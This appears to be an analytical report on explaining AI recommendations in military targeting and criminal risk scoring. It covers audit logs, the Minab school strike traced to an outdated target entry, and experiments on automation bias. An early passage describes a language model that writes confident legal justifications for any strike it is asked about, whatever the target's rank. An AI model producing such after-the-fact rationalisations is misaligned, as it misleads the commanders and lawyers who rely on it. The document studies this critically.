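> The vehicle is a missile launcher and so a military objective by its nature. Destroying it would remove an immediate threat to friendly forces. Surveillance shows no civilians nearby, so the expected harm is not excessive.

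The language model's paragraph may justify the strike if its facts are right, but it does not explain why the lorry was fourth on the list. A separate program computed the ranking, and the language model received only the result. It would have written much the same paragraph if the lorry had been twelfth. An officer can check this by giving the model the files of all twelve vehicles without their ranks. If it writes an equally confident paragraph for each, the paragraphs cannot explain the order.

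A model will tend to justify a strike when staff ask it to, so the fact that it wrote a justification is poor evidence that the strike is lawful. A legal adviser would learn more by asking for the strongest case against the strike and for a list of the facts on which the legal argument depends. Either request might reveal a problem she had missed, though she would have to check it herself.

The legal reasoning in a draft can also be correct but start from a false database entry. The school in Minab stood on ground that had once been inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing the target, and no draft justification for the strike has become public.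 But a model working from the old entry could have written, without any error in legal reasoning, that the building belonged to a naval base and that the attack was lawful.

In the targeting process that Defense One describes, intelligence staff build the list of targets, a specialist matches them to weapons, and then the lawyer advises the commander, using facts she gets from other people. To catch an error like the one in Minab, she would have to find out when somebody last checked the entry for the building, and a well-written justification might not include that date.

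## Tracing a recommendation back to its data

An output's provenance is the record of which data went into it, where they came from and how old they are, including when somebody last checked each database entry. It is the answer to the second of the user's five questions. Hardly anyone could reconstruct it from memory months later, so the software has to keep an audit log, a running record of what went into each output and what people then did with it.

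### What a log has to hold

For the lorry under the trees, a usable log might look like this. The entries are invented.

| What the log records | Entry for the lorry | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Each source and its date | Drone video, 06:10 today; radio intercept, last night; satellite picture, a week old | Whether fresher material existed |
| Each database entry, who made it and from what | Map layer: "disused track", entered by an analyst from a picture taken in March | Whether the entry is older than the pictures |
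| Model version | Vehicle classifier 4.2, installed on Monday | Whether the unit's error count applies to this version |
| Threshold and who set it | 0.80, lowered from 0.90 on Tuesday by the operations officer | Whether the software would have marked the lorry last week |
| The output as it appeared | "Missile launcher", 0.87, fourth of twelve | What the officer saw |
| Changes and approvals | Officer forwarded it at 06:52; commander approved at 06:58 | Who knew what, and when |

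An investigator works backwards through the log, starting with the approval and what was on the commander's screen at 06:58. She then runs the saved version of the model on the saved inputs and checks that it produces the same label and rank. If it doesn't, something that mattered is missing from the log. A language model may word its answer differently each time, so the log has to keep the text itself. Next she traces each input to the office that supplied it and asks who last confirmed it. When she finds a mistake, she corrects it and runs the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the mistake did not produce it.

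The log also has to keep old entries after somebody corrects them. If an office fixes its map the day after a strike and the software overwrites the old version, the investigator will find only the corrected map, not the one the commander used. With a complete log, she can also trace one bad entry to every other recommendation that relied on it.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite pictures that The New York Times (2026) examined show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, and the watchtowers near the building disappeared. The school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

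People briefed on the preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labeled the building a military target when it gave Central Command, the headquarters running the war, the data used to set the strike's coordinates.

At least one analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report. Staff reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

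Every location in the database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person quoted in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) said the agency for this building was "probably" either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff. A log that named the responsible office would have removed this uncertainty.

The last chance to catch the error was in the software staff use to prepare targets. It had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which draws on CNN. Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

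### What is on the record

The Pentagon has confirmed almost none of this. Lawmakers say that the officer leading the investigation submitted a report in April and that Central Command has held it since. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the findings were still unpublished in late November. In one of the few official statements, a US commander said in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). This seems inconsistent with the satellite pictures, which show the school outside the fence.

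Anyone can check the satellite pictures and the video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the base next door. The accounts of the DIA's coding, the 2019 remark and the bypassed alerts all come from unnamed people. In July, 25 senators set out much the same sequence in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), but they took these details from press reports and added "if accurate", so the letter is not independent confirmation. The unnamed sources also disagree about what the database called the building. One told the *Post* that it was listed as a factory, while Cohen's sources describe the site as a naval base.

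Counts of the dead also differ. The conflict research group Airwars identified 157 people by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to an Associated Press article quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, and Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175. The Airwars count is the best documented, since other people can check the names. Its upper limit of 168 deaths matches the number of children reported by Iranian state media, so someone may have mistaken a total for a count of children.

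The part AI played is in dispute. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blame the analysts who build target lists years ahead. They think the compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades, and say that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. Officials also told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But O'Connor mentions media reports that blame over-reliance on AI, among other things. The *Post* reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, ranked them and issued precise coordinates, but did not establish that Maven did any of this for the school.

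These accounts can be reconciled. People put the wrong label in the database, and software may then have selected the building from it. The evidence for the wrong label is fairly strong, because several news organisations reported it from their own sources. There is no comparable evidence about what Maven did with the label.

### An accurate explanation of a wrong entry

Suppose that Maven did recommend the building and could explain its recommendations perfectly. An officer might then have told the commander, "The system ranked this building highly because the database lists it as part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and you have made naval targets a priority." This explanation would be entirely faithful to how the system ranked the building, even though the building was a school. An engineer could confirm that by deleting the database entry and watching the rank fall.

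Heat maps, Shapley values and counterfactuals would all have missed the outdated label, because they show how an output depends on the inputs but don't check whether the inputs are correct. The officer would have given the commander a reason to look again by saying, "This label is more than ten years old, and nobody has checked it against a recent picture." Albergotti points out that an internet search could have been enough to find the school, which was included even in Iranian business listings.

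The date the officer gives could mislead, so a log needs separate dates for the imagery, the label and the last review, with a note of what the reviewer looked at. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence was complete, and should have shown the school's separate grounds. The label was older than the imagery, so giving the imagery's date would have been misleading. The date of the last review would have been even more misleading, because staff had reviewed the site several times without changing the label.

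Software can also make an old label look new, because a ranking computed today carries today's date even if the entry behind it is from 2012. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, warns that if Maven carried over old target codes without checking them, it may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence".

A military can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade, and gave the US military the wrong building. It was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. A log of who last verified the site, and how, would have shown them whether anyone had.

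### Warnings that people passed over

A serious objection to relying heavily on records is that people can ignore them. If the reports about Minab are right, better records would not have helped, because the system flagged the data as old for its users and commanders went ahead anyway, even though the duty to verify targets already required them to check.

The senators point out that the administration spent weeks planning the war, so lack of time is a poor excuse. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but only the entries with warnings needed another look. If analysts were unable to update everything before the strikes began, as The New Arab reports, someone could have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list.

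So the objection is right about the alerts. An alert that an entry is old gives little idea of what is wrong with it, and such alerts may be so common that staff stop reading them. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. The objection is weaker against the 2019 remark, which never reached the people choosing targets. "This appears to have become a school" identifies a specific problem. A commander in a hurry might approve a hundred old entries, but would have been much less likely to approve that one. A link between the two systems might well have saved the school, though nobody can be sure.

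Designers can also make a warning harder to ignore. The software could refuse to forward a target whose label has expired until a named officer confirms it or types in a reason for going ahead. Officers under pressure would sometimes type "urgent" and proceed. Even then, an investigator would know whom to ask, and an officer who has to sign for a building may take another look at it. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. The public still does not know whether Central Command used this step before the strike, but a proper log would make that quick to check.

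Somebody also has to be allowed to read the log. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". According to Cohen's sources, the third stage of the standard review after a notable strike, in which analysts examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July. They also say that Central Command restricted what the investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although the material could have helped commanders still ordering strikes on Iran. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The investigation may be a reasonable way to establish fault, but relying on it delays finding out which other entries in the database are just as old.

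### Intelligence with no stated origin

Israeli commanders may not have known even whether their intelligence came from human analysts or from AI. In a Washington Post investigation of the Israeli army's use of AI, published fourteen months into the Gaza war, a former senior military official said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate which. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but the reports sent up the chain of command did not include that information. "Everything was treated as the same," said another former official, who doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew the difference.

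A commander who doesn't know where a finding came from cannot apply what the army has learned about the source. An internal audit found that some of the systems for processing Arabic misinterpreted key slang. Hamas operatives often used *batikh* (watermelon) to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish the two meanings. A commander who read only that "intelligence indicates" a bomb would not know that the report relied on machine-processed Arabic, and so would have no reason to ask for a linguist.

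If a report doesn't state where its findings came from, nobody can tell whether two of them are independent, so analysts can't reliably use one to confirm the other. Analysts traditionally needed at least two independent sources before a target entered the Israeli army's target bank. The rule for Lavender required two pieces of human intelligence to back up each prediction. Two people familiar with the work said that the army cut this to one at the start of the war, and another said that soldiers sometimes skipped the checks altogether.

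The army told the *Post* that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians, and an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off. Neither statement addresses the complaint about the reports, because an officer can sign off on a finding without knowing that software produced it. The complaint is based on the accounts of a few unnamed former officials, some of whom opposed the shift to AI.

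### A wrong entry in a criminal record

Courts have the same problem when a risk tool uses another person's record. Suppose a bail tool gives a man named Cole four points for two court dates that another man of the same name missed. The pretrial officer tells the judge that the missed dates account for four of Cole's eight points. This explanation accurately describes how the tool scored him, but Cole may go to jail because of another man's missed dates.

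The officer could prevent this by adding the numbers of the two cases the dates came from, the court that supplied them, and the fact that the software matched the records by name and year of birth, without fingerprints. Cole's lawyer can then ask for the two files and find another man's address in them. Cole can also say at once that the cases aren't his, whereas nobody in Minab could object to the database entry.

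After the court's file is corrected, the county still has to recalculate the score and tell everyone who received the old one, because printed reports will continue to show it. If the county has logged the inputs to each score, it can also look for other defendants whose records the software matched in the same way.

Finding the wrong input may not be enough if the tool is secret. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler has written about Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was up for parole in 2016. He found a wrong answer about his disciplinary record in his COMPAS assessment. But he needed a faithful account of the model to show the parole board how much that answer had raised his score. Because the weights were secret, he could not show this, and the board denied him parole.

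## How explanations change decisions

Even a faithful, complete and well-sourced explanation may not improve a decision. Researchers have tested whether explanations help soldiers, cadets, hospital staff and people recruited online, and have interviewed judges about risk scores. The results conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

### Four things a study can measure

Understanding is how well a user can predict what the system would do in a different case. An officer who understands why the system labelled the lorry as it did can predict that masking the lifting arm will change the label. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Acceptance is how often people follow the advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones, so researchers can measure it only if they know which recommendations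 were correct.

Accepting more AI recommendations can be good or bad. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and an officer reviews them under three conditions.

| | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |
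| Explanation B | 62 | 18 | 80 | 64 |

Both explanations raise acceptance from 70 to 80, but the officer makes 14 more correct decisions with A and 6 fewer with B. A researcher who counted only approvals would rate the two explanations equally. Measuring trust can be misleading in the same way. For example, several kinds of Shapley values made the fraud reviewers more confident but not reliably more accurate.

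### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, is the largest of the recent military experiments. They built a close copy of a real targeting system's interface and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

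*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), written by one of the study's three investigators, reports that in the main comparison, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated this difference.

The "explainable" version seems to have been simple. According to a reader who commented on Schneier's post, the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data. If so, participants learned something about what information the system had used, the second of the user's five questions, but not what had influenced its output, which a counterfactual or a heat map might have shown them. The experiment therefore supports showing commanders the sources behind a recommendation more than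 it supports the methods that researchers usually call explainable AI.

Shereshevsky's account includes no approval rates, so it is also unclear how the difference disappeared. Participants could have approved more of the software's strikes, fewer of the human officers' strikes, or both. According to the abstract, explanations reduced aversion, which suggests that approval of the software's strikes rose, at least relative to approval of the human officers' strikes.

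Even a clear rise would not show that the decisions improved. A careful officer might be right to refuse a strike that would kill many civilians. If three lines of source data make her as willing to approve it as she would be if a colleague had recommended it, she has become less averse to the software, but she may have approved a bad strike. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which is encouraging, but people can think hard and still approve the wrong target. To measure appropriate reliance, the researchers would have to include recommendations that they knew were wrong and that participants could recognise as wrong.

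Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias, but that finding depends on what the researchers compared. In *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the three investigators had planned to ask whether personnel would defer more to intelligence from AI than to intelligence from people. By that standard, someone who approves every strike, whether AI or a person recommends it, shows no bias towards machines. He would still show automation bias in the usual sense when he approved a strike that the software was plainly wrong to recommend. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

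### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin used a task with right answers. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. About half the advice was wrong. Neither adviser gave reasons, but participants learned whether the adviser had been tested extensively on such images or was still in testing.

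The researchers compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education. To study wrong advice, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
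| Changed their answer after advice, according to the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as the researchers counted it | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The article does not reconcile its two sets of figures for switching, but in both, cadets switched a little over half as often as the public. They also followed wrong advice less than half as often, and this difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, sex, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI and performance in practice.

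The figures for rejecting right advice are much less informative, because Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. The design would produce about 524 easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, and the analysis includes 516, so it almost certainly includes rounds in which a cadet and the AI agreed from the start. The advice was right in roughly 258 of the 516 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets turned down almost nine out of ten pieces of good advice. It is far more likely that most of them had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers concede that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer, but they still conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, which their numbers don't support.

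Rejecting good advice is still dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*. They say its combat system had correctly identified an airliner as civilian before the crew overrode it.

The cadets also switched more often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of the time) than when they were told it was still in testing (4.6 per cent), while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. A vendor that falsely claimed its software had passed thorough tests might persuade the cadets more easily than the public.

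No one would have predicted these results from questionnaires. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust in AI was 0.61 among cadets and 0.59 among the public. The cadets were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers, and the two attitudes nearly cancelled out in the average.

The researchers suspect that the cadets' education explains their better results, but say they can't prove it. A larger share of the cadets than of the public were men, and the cadets answered in 2025, three years after the public did and after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, and skilled people need less advice, whatever they have learned about AI. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

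### Labels on a screen in Australia

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment run in Australia in August and September 2024. In it, 81 trainee officers watched video clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot. Each played a gunner in a shelter 500 metres from the colleagues they were protecting, with orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In the clips, a stranger walked into view carrying a rifle, a camera, a gun or a phone. Some clips included boxes and labels like those of commercial object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

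The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often participants decided correctly at either video resolution. In one series of clips, participants made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. The analysis found no overall benefit from correct labels, though one would expect them to prevent some of those mistakes, and no harm from wrong labels.

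With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels might be wrong, which probably encouraged them to rely on their own eyes. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer account of the same experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. The conclusion therefore doesn't cover an officer who is unsure what a grey shape under trees is.

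A box marked "rifle" gives the software's conclusion but not the reasons for it, so the labels were not explanations. Of these three military studies, only the Israeli one varied how much participants learned about the basis of a recommendation. The other two are mainly evidence of how people treat unexplained advice.

### What judges do with risk scores

Most evidence from courts is likewise about scores, not explanations of them. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on how well risk tools predict, how they compare with judges, and what happens when judges use them. Good results on one of these questions don't guarantee good results on another, since a judge may ignore a tool that predicts better than she does. Drawing mainly on American research, they conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges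 often override the recommendations, and there is little evidence about when this makes decisions better or worse.

In one of the few field experiments, Kosuke Imai and colleagues arranged for the court in Dane County, Wisconsin, to receive the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases. Receiving it had little overall effect on the court's decisions. The tool's weights are public, so secrecy can't be the reason.

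Judges are sometimes right to override a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges can use relevant facts missing from a tool's data, such as signs of remorse, but can also be influenced by irrelevant things, such as their own fatigue. An explanation might help a judge tell good reasons for overriding a score from bad ones. If she knows that missed court dates raised Mr Hall's score, the jail's log gives her good grounds to override the score. But knowing how the tool added up his points probably won't stop her from overriding it because he slouched.

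In Virginia, judges could use a risk tool to identify people convicted of nonviolent offences who might safely receive something other than prison. According to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, 46 per cent of the offenders who qualified for assessment scored as low risk, but only 42 per cent of those received an alternative sentence. Use of the tool varied widely from judge to judge. A strong majority of the judges surveyed said that their areas lacked adequate alternatives to prison, so algorithm aversion may not be the main reason for the low rate. Explaining the score would not change the sentence when a judge already agrees that an offender is low risk but has nowhere else to send him.

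In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials about a new sentencing tool in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Better explanations of the tool's scores would not help judges who never look at them. Pruss attributes the judges' behavior to county customs about presentence reports, changes the state's sentencing commission made to the tool after years of opposition, and poor communication with judges about it, rather than to distrust of algorithms.

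Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts. Unlike the judges described above, these judges used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures. Some used a score to defend a decision they expected to be unpopular. Suppose a judge has already decided to release a man accused of assault, sees that he scored 2, and cites the score in case he offends again. Court statistics would show that she followed the tool, although it did not change her decision. Her stated reason would be plausible but unfaithful, like the officer's story about the raised tube.

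Riley (2024) summarises evidence that pretrial tools often do little to reduce jailing, and that any reduction shrinks, sometimes within months. Riley adds that judges may more often override the tools in favour of white defendants and against Black and Latino defendants. A county that tracked only how often judges followed the tool could miss this disparity, because judges can override it equally often for two groups, but mostly to release defendants in one and to detain those in the other.

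### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Experiments outside the army and the courts have tested explanations more directly. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people use an AI's help to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words or a short argument.

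People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, like explanation B in the invented example. This is understandable, since most of the explanations were arguments for the AI's answer, and a decent argument for an answer makes people more inclined to choose it, even when it is wrong.

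In a 2022 meta-analysis, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people with AI advice and explanations did better than people with no AI, but no better than people with the advice alone. A larger meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024 covered 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. These averages combine very different tasks and explanations, so they don't show that every kind of explanation is useless. Given these results, though, a vendor who claims that its explanations improve decisions has the burden of proving it.

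Explanations have worked better when people could easily check them. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to find the way out of mazes with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer easy to spot, people followed bad advice less often. A path drawn on a maze is easy to check because anyone can see where it goes through a wall. The officer's remark about the lifting arm has some of the same advantage, since the commander can look for an arm on the screen but can't check "the arm contributed 0.30 to the launcher score" that way.

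#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can defer to the machine. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked 199 people to choose which ingredients to replace to cut a meal's carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simply showing an explanation did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an army that chose software based on officers' preferences might well choose a design that reduced it less.

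Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation also has a drawback. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. People defend an answer once they have given it, so a judge who writes down a provisional sentence before seeing a risk score, as suggested earlier, may also become too reluctant to change it.

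#### Where people look

An explanation can draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, wore eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed an AI's suggested changes to a shift plan. Each person reviewed six suggestions with brief explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

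With explanations, the median share of time people spent looking at the advice rose from 18.8 to 23.7 per cent, and the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. The plan is where a manager would notice that a suggestion leaves the night shift short of staff. People accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident either way.

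Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye, but people may instead have checked less than they should have. The study did not measure whether people accepted good suggestions and rejected bad ones, so it can't show which is true. It is also small, and a shift plan is very different from a target list. But the concern applies directly to an officer whose screen shows a paragraph of reasons beside the drone video, since he could spend his twenty seconds reading instead of watching.

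The same staff had trouble judging how certain a forecast was. The software forecast how many nurses a ward would need and shaded the range of likely values, using a wider band when the forecast was less certain. Staff often failed to pick out the most or least certain days, even though a button on the screen opened an explanation of the shading. The bands lowered their average confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change how well they read the forecasts themselves. An officer who passes on a range or a probability should therefore also explain what it means.

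### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. The Australian trainees could see the rifle or the camera, so they had little use for a label. Nobody can tell by looking at a defendant whether he will come to court. Advice matters most when people can't see the answer, but that is also when they are least able to catch mistakes in the advice. An explanation can help if it directs them to something they can check, such as a date, a court file or the number of wheels on a lorry.

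The West Point cadets answered before they received any advice, which tends to make people stick to their own view. Maven's users see a yellow box already drawn around the vehicle. Officers may therefore follow Maven's wrong labels more often than the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice suggests.

How often the advice is wrong also matters. When half of it is wrong, people soon have reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A system that is right 98 times in 100 gives an officer little practice at catching its mistakes, and he may have stopped looking by the time one appears. This complicates the case for relying on tested accuracy, because people may check a more accurate system less carefully.

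High stakes seem to make people warier of machines. In the Israeli experiment, participants preferred human advice most strongly when many civilians might die. Wariness can protect civilians if the software is wrong, but it can also lead a commander to dismiss a correct warning that a building is a school.

Someone with ten seconds to decide can't both read an explanation and check it against the evidence, so the explanation may serve mainly as reassurance. A judge preparing for a hearing can ask for the court file and check the explanation against it. This may be one reason to expect explanations to help more in court than in a fast-moving military operation, although the experiments have not compared the two.

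Users also differ in how they respond to AI recommendations. Kahn and colleagues summarise earlier work in which people with a little knowledge of AI were more prone to automation bias than people with a lot. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, reports that experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately with AI agents that were relatively explainable. People who did not consider themselves experts were more likely to accept an agent's recommendations when it presented them differently each time. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, so it is unclear how far the result extends to recommendations about military targets. Still, it shows that presentation can change acceptance without improving the advice.

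### What a scenario leaves out

Survey respondents know that nobody will die because of their answers. They take one case at a time, are usually rested, and may be more careful than usual because researchers are watching. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and cadets earned a small amount of course credit for it. An officer in a war may have been awake for twenty hours, with a queue of targets and a commander pressing for more.

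This is why the Israeli experiment can't settle the dispute over Lavender. One reader of Schneier's post noticed that the experiment's finding of aversion seems to conflict with the reports of officers approving names in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. But the reports could also be right, because someone who hesitates over a single strike in a survey might still approve the fortieth name of the night without much thought.

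Emotions also differ between a study and a war. According to the reader who described the Israeli study's design, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. A questionnaire filled in on an ordinary day can't reproduce how an officer feels after his friends have been killed.

Individual experiments also leave out the organisation around the user. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures might instruct staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed them would make the same mistakes as one with automation bias, but training him to be sceptical would not help much if the procedures forbade it. Judges in a laboratory also don't face re-election, a full jail or a reporter asking why they released someone. Esthappan's interviews suggest that such pressures affect whether judges use a score at all.

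Experiments on single recommendations cannot show the effect of greatly increasing their number. Shereshevsky gives the example of human staff who find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. Armies have never had to attack every lawful target, and often lacked the means to. He worries that software will remove this practical limit and lead to far more destruction, even if every strike is lawful. His argument is theoretical, but if it is right, explanations that speed up each approval could increase the destruction even if they also made each decision more accurate.

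Researchers could test some of this in peacetime. In a large exercise, an army could give explanations to a randomly chosen half of its targeting staffs, plant a few wrong recommendations among hundreds of right ones, and count how many of the wrong ones each half catches on the third night. A court could repeat the Dane County experiment, giving every judge the score but only half of them an explanation of what produced it.

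## How officers, lawyers and judges are taught

Most AI courses for officers and lawyers teach them to use the software and check its output. Hardly any require students to explain an AI recommendation to someone who may reject it, although commanders and judges will ask them to do so.

### What American officers practise

The Marine Corps has ordered every Marine, active or reserve, to complete a 45-minute online AI course by 31 December 2026, according to *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026). West Point, the academy for future army officers, teaches a full introductory course, which the academy's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes as compulsory from the class of 2029 on. Cadets who aren't studying engineering can add three more courses, on programming, preparing data and building AI models.

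Mid-career officers attend the Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) describes a one-day wargame there, and *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a longer elective. *Lethality, innovation, and transformation though AI education* (Yandura, 2025) describes a short module that six students at the college's school for planners designed for the class after theirs.

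| Course | Who attends, and for how long | What they practise | Do they explain a recommendation to anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps basic AI course | Every Marine, 45 minutes | Basic AI literacy | Not a stated aim |
| West Point, AI105 | All first-year cadets | Designing programs and solving problems with AI | Not a stated aim |
| School of Advanced Military Studies | One class of planners, ten and a half hours over three days | Using AI tools, ethics, leading units that have AI | Not a stated aim |
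| Staff college wargame | 32 officers, two hours of instruction and a day's exercise | Testing plans with a language model and correcting it | Only to one another |
| Staff college elective | 130 officers, 48 hours | Building AI agents | They brief classmates on the agent they built |

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by instructors and students who built the wargame, gives the fullest account of it. Two groups of 16 officers played the staff of a large force in the Indo-Pacific. They entered each unit's task, purpose and location, and a language model returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, fuel and new intelligence. The officers conferred for 60 to 90 seconds, corrected what they doubted and began the next turn. When the model underestimated the enemy's missile salvos, for example, they made the enemy deadlier. Each turn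 lasted 15 to 25 minutes, so the officers had time to read the text before conferring, but they had very little time to discuss where a figure came from.

The builders want the army to teach every officer from major upward to build such tools, write prompts that keep them within doctrine, and quickly check and override their output. They don't include explaining that output to others. Checking matters for explanation too, but the officer still has to tell someone who wasn't in the room what he checked and why he believed the rest.

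The elective comes closer, because its students brief their classmates on how their own software works. But a commander asks about one output from software that somebody else built, and an officer could give an excellent talk on his own agent without ever having had to answer that kind of question.

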